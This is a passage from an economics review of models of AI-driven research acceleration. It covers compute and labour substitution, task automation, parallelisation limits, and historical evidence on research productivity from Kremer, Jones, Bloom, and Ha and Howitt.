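#### Compute or experiments?

AI researchers need compute mainly to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs in the CES function doubles effort whatever the value of ρ, so the condition for continued acceleration goes back to φ + λ > 1 and the ceiling disappears.

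A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the company's largest models. More efficient algorithms do not increase the number of such experiments the company can run, because they also let it train a larger flagship model, and the useful experiments then have to be larger too. The company could run more of them only if it had more chips or stopped making its largest models larger.

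Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. He also thinks the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. Progress did not slow, as it should have if these experiments were essential.

One commenter questioned this history. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full model. The number of such experiments at each company may therefore have held steady. Davidson believed companies' largest runs had come to use a bigger share of their compute, but he wasn't confident.

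#### An argument from symmetry

Another commenter pointed out that the CES function treats labour and compute alike. If unlimited labour can make research only a few times faster, then unlimited compute can also make it only a few times faster. A company with today's researchers and only an abacus could have used the same formula to conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

Davidson did not accept this example, because the calculation assumes that both inputs are currently useful. If researchers had only an abacus, compute would be the bottleneck, and equal weights would be the wrong starting point. He thinks equal weights are roughly right today, since AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and those researchers still ask for more chips.

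The commenter made a stronger version of this argument using historical growth rates. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while human research labour had grown by three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs had been equally important at the start, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that doubling it would raise research effort by only about one per cent. Companies would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on chips for so small a gain.

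Davidson found the historical evidence against a compute bottleneck persuasive for the simple model, but less persuasive if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has not grown by orders of magnitude, and companies would have to buy far more compute just to keep it constant as their models grew. The history is therefore compatible with a bottleneck in large experiments.

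Davidson estimates that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The exact value makes little difference at first, since ten times the labour gives between 2.8 and 3.2 times the effort across this range. With 100,000 times the labour, effort rises 20-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 316-fold if it is 0. He concludes that limited compute probably would not prevent the early stages of a software explosion but could well stop the later ones. He puts the chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year at 10 to 40 per cent.

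### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing estimates with one from AI companies. Growth in compute and labour is not enough to estimate σ, because compute also became much cheaper relative to wages. They therefore compare the mix of inputs that each company bought with the prices it faced. If a company chooses the cheapest mix, the CES function implies

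ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. The company then raises its compute per employee fivefold if σ is 0.7, tenfold if σ is 1, and a hundredfold if σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. With compute as the second input, they estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If that is right, labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling. With equal weights, a hundred times the labour would give about 35 times the effort.

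They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they assume is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

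The results conflict because one model uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could easily replace labour. But their AI models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies would spend a growing share of their money on increasingly expensive experiments if they could not easily replace those experiments with labour.

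There is a statistical reason to doubt the simpler model. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed greatly. However, the data for the simpler model are better. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that each company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

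This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for every company in every year. That makes companies seem to respond very little to the price of experiments, so it may account for much of the near-zero estimate. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

Other weaknesses affect both models. The staff numbers include people outside research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Companies choose their staff and compute together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. The analysis treats all labour as the same, so it cannot show what smarter or faster researchers would achieve. Whitfill and Wu got the same conflict in every alternative version they tried. The estimates therefore do little to narrow the range of possible ceilings, which still runs from no ceiling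 to one that labour has already reached.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Compute for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists the compute needed to train AI systems, the compute needed to run them, and human labour, which becomes scarce if AI can help with only some parts of the research process. Economists study a shortage of human labour by dividing research into tasks.

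The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the earlier growth models) uses such a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In it, the effect of AI on a field depends mainly on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. A field can therefore gain little from a highly productive AI system if the system can do only a few of the tasks. Jones intends the model to apply to fields as different as cancer treatment and software design, where these quantities may differ greatly.

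Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a similar approach to AI research, partly to avoid treating enough weak researchers as equivalent to an exceptional one. Tadepalli instead assumes that some tasks are impossible for a given AI system, no matter how many copies of it are running.

Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks. Let X be the amount of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers, and L the number of people. If a company assigns both in the best way, its research capacity is

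R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below 1. The formula applies when there is enough AI labour for people to leave the automated tasks to it. Otherwise people also work on those tasks, and capacity is L + X.

As AI labour grows without limit, its term disappears and capacity approaches

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

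If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, capacity can rise to at most L/0.1², a 100-fold increase. People can all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, which gives each of those tasks ten times as much labour. Capacity rises by another factor of ten because abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. If σ were 0, it could not make up for this scarcity, and capacity would rise only tenfold.

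The table shows capacity relative to the same number of people without AI, with σ at 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour adds almost nothing to research capacity. When it can do 99 per cent of them, capacity over the same range is roughly proportional to AI labour. Capacity in a field could therefore appear to grow almost linearly with AI labour or hardly at all, depending on which tasks AI still can't do.

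These figures are for research capacity, not the pace of progress, which rises less than capacity if researchers duplicate one another's work.

This ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, unlike one set by a fixed number of chips. When the share of tasks AI can do goes from 90 to 99 per cent, the ceiling rises from 100 to 10,000. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if AI never does every task. Tadepalli shows that this requires AI systems to improve fast enough in two ways at once, by taking on more tasks, which raises the ceiling, and by doing more work with each chip, which increases the supply of AI labour. If only the supply grows, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, and if only the number of tasks grows, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour ever more thinly.

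Tadepalli estimates a separate r, the returns to research, for efficiency gains and for AI taking on new tasks, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli takes the rate of efficiency gains from published measurements of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result has fallen. The rate at which AI takes on new tasks is based on the length of software and research tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people, according to Tadepalli's estimate of how research work is distributed.

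The baseline estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1, but the data are also compatible with both being below 1. Growth kept accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs over plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion.

The largest uncertainty in the model is the rate of efficiency gains, while σ hardly affects the result. That does not settle the dispute over compute, because the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that run experiments and train new models. It also assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length, but AI might still be unable to do a short task that needs a laboratory or a conversation with a customer.

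### Work that has to happen in order

The Cobb-Douglas and CES functions allow research to go arbitrarily fast if enough people and equipment are added at once. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this is wrong. His paper *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) starts from the observation that copying a factory doubles output, while copying a research team may only repeat the same ideas. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

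Economists already account for duplicated research effort by raising labour to an exponent below 1, but in such a model a large enough workforce can still achieve any speed. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, would double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements and test them, usually over several rounds.

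A power law, by contrast, implies that enough research input could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, though the amount needed is absurdly large. Suppose doubling normally takes two years, which is about 105,000 periods of ten minutes. If output rises with the square root of research input, doubling in ten minutes would take about 11 billion times the usual input.

Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelisation technology. This is whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software that lets a team of AI agents work together on one project. Useful research input is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the ability to use it in parallel:

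useful research input = min(R, P)

R is the raw research input, and P is the most input that current methods can divide up. This rule leaves the usual model unchanged until R reaches P, after which more researchers do not increase output unless methods improve.

A company cannot divide up AI research by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Trammell shows that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose what to try, and their choices depend on earlier results.

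Some computations in an experiment also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. If a project needs ten experiments that each take a month and depend on the previous result, it takes ten months however many researchers work on it. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's plans, which gets harder as their number grows.

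#### Can methods keep up with the number of researchers?

The limit P can rise as technology improves, so it need not stop a feedback loop. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual model still holds.
- If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input, growth still explodes, but later.
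- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Suppose progress is linear in useful research input and φ is 0, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to useful input divided by the level of technology. Suppose also that each doubling of technology lets a company run four times as many AI researchers, and that R and P start out equal.

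| Increase in P with each doubling of technology | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times or more | 0.5 | The same explosion as in the usual model |
| 2.8 times | 0.71 | A slower explosion |
| 2 times | 1 | Steady exponential growth |

Raw research input quadruples with each doubling in all three rows. Forecasters who knew only the past growth rates of software and research input could not tell which row applied. Still, if software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, there will be no explosion in Trammell's model either. If it has improved faster, as Forethought concluded, the outcome also depends on how fast P rises.

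Trammell concedes that a shortage of raw research input was probably the more important limit for most of history, because methods for working in parallel improved quickly enough. But he argues that automation could increase the number of researchers much faster than ever before. This also makes the theory hard to test, because data from periods when research stayed below a ceiling would not reveal it.

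Trammell also expects automation to raise the ceiling at first, perhaps by a lot. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. AI could also speed up research without adding more systems, for example if each system becomes more intelligent. But copies of one model currently tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

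Davidson had considered a related limit, in which the gains from more research effort are roughly linear at first and then shrink steeply because experiments have to be done in sequence. He rejected it because it would imply that expanding research in other sciences beyond a certain point is useless, and he knew of no case where that had happened. This objection need not apply to Trammell's version, because the ceiling may have risen along with the number of researchers. But for the same reason, past growth cannot show how close AI companies are to the ceiling now. Trammell proposes to find out by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

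## Which models fit the history of research and productivity growth?

The longest record that economists have compared with these models is of world population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used it to trace the pace of invention back a million years, long before anyone counted researchers or measured productivity. The much better data from the twentieth century contradict the simple equation that roughly fits the earlier record, and economists still disagree about what should replace that equation.

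### A million years of population growth

Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so the number of inventions is proportional to population. In his simplest version, each invention also improves technology by a constant percentage, so technology grows at the rate gp, where p is population and g is the research productivity of one person. This is Romer's equation with the whole population in place of researchers, and the exponents on population and existing technology are both 1.

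To connect technology with population, Kremer borrows an idea from Thomas Malthus: for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. The amount of land does not change, so each extra person lowers output per head. When an invention raises incomes, population grows until income falls back to its old level. If output is proportional to A p^α, income per person is proportional to A p^(α−1). For income to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at 2/3, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Together the two assumptions give

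growth rate of population = g p / (1 − α)

A world of a billion people should therefore grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a world of 500 million. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would also grow at a constant percentage rate.

The table gives some of Kremer's figures, most of which he took from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column would show the same value in every row.

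| Date | World population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (per cent a year) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 9.9 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
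| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Growth clearly sped up as population rose. In Kremer's main regression, each extra billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to annual growth, and population accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The evidence that growth was proportional to population is weaker. In 4000 BC, growth per billion people was almost 20 times what the regression implies, but this hardly affects the fit because growth was so slow then. Kremer suggests that population may have grown faster than predicted in early history because people were still settling new land.

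The early figures are also very uncertain. Estimates for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and experts disagree widely. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people, while Edward Deevey, another of Kremer's sources, gives 86.5 million. On Deevey's figures, population grew less than a sixth as fast in the 4,000 years after 4000 BC as in the 4,000 years before, even though it was 16 times as large at the start of the later period. Kremer still gets a similar slope from Deevey's whole series, and slopes between 0.50 and 0.82 from the three alternative sets of estimates he tried.

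Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the relationship between population and growth, not create it. If historians underestimate population at one date, growth to the next date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. This argument doesn't apply if the historians filled gaps with their own theory of economic growth. Kremer replies that McEvedy and Jones seem to believe in sudden jumps after great inventions followed by long pauses, which is not his theory.

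#### Regions that lost contact

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from each other, so it doesn't use ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas left the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island with almost no contact. If these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more potential inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

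By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by area. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs and could not make fire, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 24.

This evidence is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. When he tuned his equation to match the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas. Matching the Old World also required an effect of population about six times as large as the one in his regressions.

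#### What the long record implies about λ and φ

Kremer also tried the general idea production function, with exponents λ on people and φ on knowledge. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to

p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

He estimated this combined exponent at between 0.9 and 1.4. If it is 1, λ must equal 1 + (1−α)(1−φ). If φ were above 1, growth would have sped up more than it has in modern times, so φ is at most 1 and λ is then at least 1. The long record therefore seems to favour the linear rule for people, or one in which research output rises more than proportionally with their number.

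A model in which population has no effect on technological growth could fit the same record. With λ at zero and φ at about 4, technological growth depends only on the existing level of technology, and population follows technology. Kremer rejects this model because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which would have raised its growth rate eightfold if the model were right.

To find both exponents, he adds a condition from modern growth. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, λ/(1−φ) must be 2. With α at 2/3, the two conditions give λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. This estimate of λ depends heavily on using population as the measure of research labour in modern times, when the research workforce has grown much faster than population. If the workforce grew by 4 per cent a year, the same algebra would give λ = 3 and φ = −5, and it's hard to believe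 that doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by eight. The estimate of 1.2 also includes the effects of everything that comes with a larger population, such as bigger markets and more specialised work, not just the effect of hiring more researchers.

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. A 1960 paper by Heinz Von Foerster and two other electrical engineers had extended a similar curve until it reached an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and richer families have fewer children. From then on, population is no longer a guide to technology, so economists need data on research itself.

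### More researchers and no faster growth

In 1995 Charles Jones compared the models of Romer and his successors with records from industrialised countries. According to Ha and Howitt's *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2006), the number of American scientists and engineers working in research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while productivity and output per person grew no faster than before.

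The growth rate in the general model is

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(φ−1)

If both exponents are 1, the growth rate does not depend on the level of knowledge and is proportional to the number of researchers. Suppose productivity initially grows by 1.4 per cent a year, its average in Ha and Howitt's data for 1950 to 2000. Five times as many researchers should then have raised growth to 7 per cent, but it came nowhere near that rate.

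Even with λ lowered to 0.5, the equation with φ at 1 predicts that growth should have risen to 3.1 per cent. Growth would have stayed roughly constant only if λ were close to zero, meaning that the number of researchers hardly affected growth.

Lowering φ can explain steady growth despite the rise in researchers, even if λ stays at 1. Forty years of growth at 1.4 per cent raises productivity by about 75 per cent. If φ is about −1.9, that increase cuts each researcher's contribution to the growth rate to a fifth of what it was, which offsets a fivefold increase in their number. The twentieth-century record is therefore evidence against Romer's combination of the two exponents, and in particular against φ = 1, but not against the claim that twice as many researchers would produce twice as much at a given moment.

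Even the case against φ = 1 may have a gap. Kremer pointed out that steady growth after the war might reflect temporary conditions or poor measurement, or that something other than invention might have become the main limit on growth. But these factors would have to mask a predicted fivefold change in growth.

Jones fixed this by setting φ below 1, which gives the semi-endogenous model. In the example above, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate at first. But problems get harder as technology advances, and growth returns to its previous rate, whereas in Romer's model it would have stayed twice as fast for ever. Technology ends up about 27 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed.

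The repaired model also implies that growth should slow once temporary sources of growth, such as longer education and a rising share of people in research, come to an end. Ha and Howitt note that, in a version Jones published in 2002, these temporary sources account for about 80 per cent of American growth in the second half of the twentieth century.

### Chips, seeds and the falling output of researchers

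Totals for a whole economy mix old industries with new ones, so Bloom and colleagues looked for falling research productivity within particular industries, products and firms. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which treats all the spending, including spending on equipment, as if it were wages.

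The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, means research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving every ten years. For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by seed yields and found research productivity falling by about 5 per cent a year, halving every 14 years. For the economy as a whole, Ha and Howitt's data show that research labour in the five largest industrial economies grew by 4.7 per cent a year between 1950 and 2000, while American productivity growth had no clear trend, so growth per researcher fell by nearly 5 per cent a year.

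Crowding among researchers could explain part of that fall. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers would by itself cut output per researcher to less than a quarter of its original level. Harder problems would then explain only the rest of the fall.

The estimates also depend on whose research one counts. The chip figures come from company spending, and the blog Nintil asks which companies to include, and whether to count suppliers such as ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories. Bloom and his colleagues tried several groups of firms, and research productivity fell much faster in the versions that Intel dominated. Their final figure is near the middle of the range. To Nintil, this sensitivity suggests that Intel may have become worse at research, which would reflect the company's management rather than how many good ideas remain.

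The objection weakens the chip example more than it weakens the general finding, because Intel's problems can't explain why seed research also became less productive. But the 18-fold figure is the best-known number in this literature, and part of it may reflect the choice of firms.

### Equal percentages or equal steps?

Another objection concerns the definition of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on an earlier version of the paper, accepted that ideas are getting harder to find in the specification that Bloom and his colleagues chose, but asked "why should that be the benchmark?" Suppose 100 researchers raise an index from 1 to 1.02 in one year and from 2 to 2.02 in a later year. Their output has halved if it is measured as a percentage increase, but is unchanged if it is measured in points.

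Philippon's claim that American productivity rises by equal amounts each year gives this objection some support. If technology normally advances this way, a falling percentage growth rate is no sign of trouble in research. But equal increases mean constant output per researcher only if the number of researchers is constant, and it rose about fivefold between 1950 and 1990. If the yearly increases were equal, each researcher in 1990 added only about a fifth as much to productivity as one in 1950. If λ is 1, φ must be about −2.4 for the increases to stay equal despite the growth in researchers. Defenders of constant output per researcher would have to show that much of the increase in research labour was irrelevant to productivity.

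For chips, measuring output in absolute rather than percentage terms turns a fall in output per researcher into an enormous rise. Some 20 doublings raised density about a millionfold, and each doubling added twice as many components to a chip as the one before. Output per researcher rose about 58,000-fold in absolute terms but fell 18-fold in percentage terms. Neither measure is constant, because the φ of about 0.8 that fits the chip record when λ is 1 lies between the values at which each would be constant. A change of units therefore doesn't restore constant research productivity in general, and for American productivity it only makes the fall smaller.

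Many growth models require research productivity to be constant in percentage terms for a constant workforce to sustain exponential growth. Bloom and his colleagues set out to test this condition, and their conclusion is about ideas "and the exponential growth they imply". Percentage terms are therefore a fair way to test those models, even if an engineer might prefer other units.

The test does not show that invention has become harder in every useful sense. A one-point rise in productivity provides the same quantity of extra goods whether the index starts at 1 or at 2. Points may therefore be the natural measure for forecasting how many goods an economy will produce, while percentages are the right measure for judging whether 2 per cent growth can continue with the same number of researchers. The choice of measure does not change how many researchers it took to go from one level to the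 next.

### Research spread over more products

Other economists explain the soaring number of researchers with the product-line models that Jones reviewed, which keep φ at 1 but let the number of products rise with population. A better aircraft engine does nothing for shampoo, so the growth rate depends on the number of researchers per product:

growth rate of A = δ (L/Q)^λ

where Q is the number of products. If Q rises in proportion to population, then L/Q depends only on the share of people who do research. Economists call these models "Schumpeterian", after Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote about growth through new products that displace old ones.

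The next table compares the three kinds of model when λ is 1 in each. In the semi-endogenous row, the workforce returns to its old growth rate after it doubles.

| Model | Research workforce doubles, population unchanged | Research workforce and population both double |
|---|---|---|
| Romer | Growth doubles for good | Growth doubles for good |
| Semi-endogenous | Growth doubles, then returns to its old rate | Growth doubles, then returns to its old rate |
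| Product-spreading | Growth doubles for good | Growth returns to its old rate once the number of products has doubled |

All three therefore allow output to be proportional to labour at a given moment, but they differ in how long the extra growth lasts. Population still matters in product-spreading models, because more people bring a greater variety of goods. Jones observes that models described as having no scale effects still have one, since a larger population raises the level of income in all of them.

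Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt used American data from the second half of the twentieth century to test the product-spreading explanation against the semi-endogenous one. Howitt was not neutral, since he had helped develop the product-spreading models, but the paper includes several results that are evidence against those models.

#### Trends since 1950

In a semi-endogenous model, the growth rate of technology moves towards r times the growth rate of research labour, and moves faster the further φ is below 1. If growth in research labour keeps slowing, productivity growth should eventually slow too. The growth rate of research labour in the five largest industrial economies fell by about 0.14 percentage points a year on average, and by 2000 it was less than a third of its 1950s level. But productivity growth fell until about 1975 and then recovered, with no significant trend overall.

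The product-spreading models instead require a steady share of resources devoted to research. American spending on research stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of national output in every year from 1957 to 2000. This fits the models well, but the fit depends on measuring research by spending. When Ha and Howitt divided the number of researchers by the number of American workers, the share rose significantly, so according to these models growth should have risen too.

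Their argument also relies on productivity growth having no trend, but the data are too noisy to establish that. The estimated trend is a fall of 0.01 percentage points a year, and the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.02. If productivity had risen by the same amount each year over those 50 years, as Philippon claims, its growth rate would have halved, falling by about 0.02 points a year. The estimate is within half a standard error of that. The data therefore fit both constant growth and growth that halves, and only constant growth is hard to reconcile with the semi-endogenous model.

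#### Moving together

A second set of tests checks for a stable long-run relationship between series. Two quantities that both drift upwards are "cointegrated" if some weighted difference between them keeps returning to a fixed average. The semi-endogenous model implies that the logarithms of productivity and research input are cointegrated. Ha and Howitt found no evidence of this for any of their three measures of research input.

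The product-spreading models imply that research input adjusted for the number of products should keep returning to an average. All seven of Ha and Howitt's adjusted measures passed this test. Ha and Howitt accept that failing to find a relationship does not show that none exists, and that 50 years may be too short if research takes a long time to affect productivity. They add that such long lags would make the semi-endogenous model of little use for policy and impossible to test with the available data. Even if they are right about this, the model could still be correct.

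#### Fit and forecasts

Ha and Howitt then compared how closely each model could reproduce the path of productivity from 1953 to 2000. The semi-endogenous model fitted slightly better, with a standard error of 4.35 against 4.49 for the product-spreading model, but it had one more free parameter. With the same number of parameters, its error rose to 4.63. A plain trend line that ignored research had a standard error of 4.67, so research data hardly helped either model explain the path of productivity within the sample.

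In the best semi-endogenous fit, λ was 1, the highest value that Ha and Howitt allowed, and φ was −4.9. When they required the fitted path to pass through the first and last observations, λ fell to 0.07 and φ rose to 1. This small change in method moved the estimate from output proportional to labour to output that hardly depends on labour. Steady trends cannot determine λ, and here the departures from the trend did not determine it either.

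The models differed more in their forecasts. Ha and Howitt estimated each one on data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used it to predict productivity from then to 2000. They did this with three ways of fitting the models, which made 12 comparisons. The average error was 4.35 for the product-spreading model and 8.51 for the semi-endogenous model, which repeatedly predicted a slowdown while productivity growth kept rising. The semi-endogenous model had the smaller error in only one of the 12 comparisons.

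Both models used the actual later figures for research input, so this tested the equations rather than anyone's ability to predict research budgets. But the 12 comparisons are far from independent, because they all cover the late 1990s. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that economists disagreed about whether the boom of those years would last. A model that wrongly predicted a slowdown by 2000 might have done much better over a longer period.

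Leaving out space and defence research, which expanded rapidly in the 1950s and early 1960s, also changes the results. Civilian research spending rose as a share of national output throughout the period, which counts against the product-spreading model. Growth in the estimated number of civilian researchers had no significant downward trend, which fits the semi-endogenous model. Ha and Howitt concede that, on trends alone, civilian data favour the semi-endogenous model, though its forecast errors were still about twice as large as those of the product-spreading model. Ha and Howitt prefer to include space and defence because much of the modern computer and aircraft industries grew out of military research.

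#### Evidence from single products

Studies of individual industries have conflicting results. Ha and Howitt cite Marios Zachariadis, who found that American industries that devoted a larger share of their output to research from 1963 to 1988 had faster growth in patents and productivity. They also cite Christopher Laincz and Pietro Peretto, who used research staff per business establishment as a proxy for research per product and found support for the product-spreading model in data from 1964 to 2001.

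The evidence on chips and seeds is harder to reconcile with that model. If research had only spread over more products, the amount of research on any one product should not have risen much, and growth per researcher within that product should have stayed the same. In chips, research effort rose 18-fold without faster progress. Part of that increase could reflect chips becoming several products, since separate teams now design processors, memory and phone chips. But explaining the whole increase this way would require about 18 times as many separate lines of research, with little useful knowledge passing between them. This seems doubtful because chipmakers share manufacturing methods across many designs.

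The two explanations can also both be true. Ha and Howitt tested a combined model, in which the number of products grows somewhat less than proportionally with population and φ is below 1. Their estimates fell outside the range this model allows, but many were imprecise, and only a third were two or more standard errors away from it.

### New tests in rich and emerging countries

Most of these tests use data from the United States or a few other rich countries. *New results and a model of scale effects on growth* (Luintel and Pourpourides, 2026) compares 19 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with 26 emerging economies. It examines whether a country grows faster when it does more research, as the original scale effect implies.

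Comparing research effort with growth raises a statistical problem. A country's growth rate fluctuates around an average, while its research effort usually keeps rising. Regressing growth on research effort can produce a meaningless result, because no multiple of a steadily rising series can track one that stays around an average. Luintel and Pourpourides address this by splitting research input into labour and capital spending. These rise together over time, so a combination of the two can stay around an average and be validly compared with growth.

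The next table gives their estimates of the effect of research labour on growth, with standard errors in brackets.

| Countries | Growth of income per person | Growth of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 26 emerging economies, 1988–2016 | 0.045 (0.018) | 0.024 (0.014) |
| The same without China and India | 0.014 (0.019) | 0.012 (0.016) |
| 19 OECD countries, 1965–2016 | 0.013 (0.009) | −0.002 (0.007) |

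For all the emerging economies together, the first figure implies that doubling research labour is associated with income growth about 3 percentage points higher. That is very large for countries that grew by an average of 2.7 per cent a year. In the OECD countries, the estimates are too small to distinguish from zero, as Jones's comparison would suggest.

Luintel and Pourpourides explain the difference with a semi-endogenous model. Emerging economies have accumulated little technology, so new technology makes up a large share of the total and extra research has a large effect on growth. The effect fades as they accumulate more technology. When Luintel and Pourpourides leave out China and India, they still find a significant scale effect. But the effect of labour drops by half or more and is no longer distinguishable from zero, so the remaining scale effect must come mainly from capital spending.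 This is weak support for the idea that the number of researchers drives growth in emerging economies generally.

A simpler explanation is that emerging economies can grow quickly by adopting methods that other countries have already developed, and their own scientists and engineers may speed this up. A larger research workforce would then be associated with faster growth even if it discovered little that was new to the world. Kremer made a related point about rich countries, arguing that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from elsewhere, not because it invented a great deal itself. National growth rates therefore reflect how well countries use ideas as much as how many they produce.

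According to Ha and Howitt, an earlier study by Hulya Ulku of 41 countries from 1981 to 1997 estimated φ at almost exactly 1, as the product-spreading models require. Luintel and Pourpourides instead explain their results with a model in which the returns to knowledge diminish. The two studies cover different countries and years and estimate different equations. Both are also harder to interpret if discoveries cross borders, because much of the research behind a country's growth then took place elsewhere.

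## How can the effect of labour be separated from the effect of harder problems?

Economists have found values of λ from almost zero to above 1, partly because research labour and technology have long risen together. When both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of the two rates. Many pairs of λ and φ give the same ratio but imply very different effects from a sudden increase in labour.

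### Three models with the same past

Technology grows at a steady rate only when extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of each further percentage gain. The ratio of technology's growth rate, g_A, to labour's, g_L, then equals r = λ/(1 − φ).

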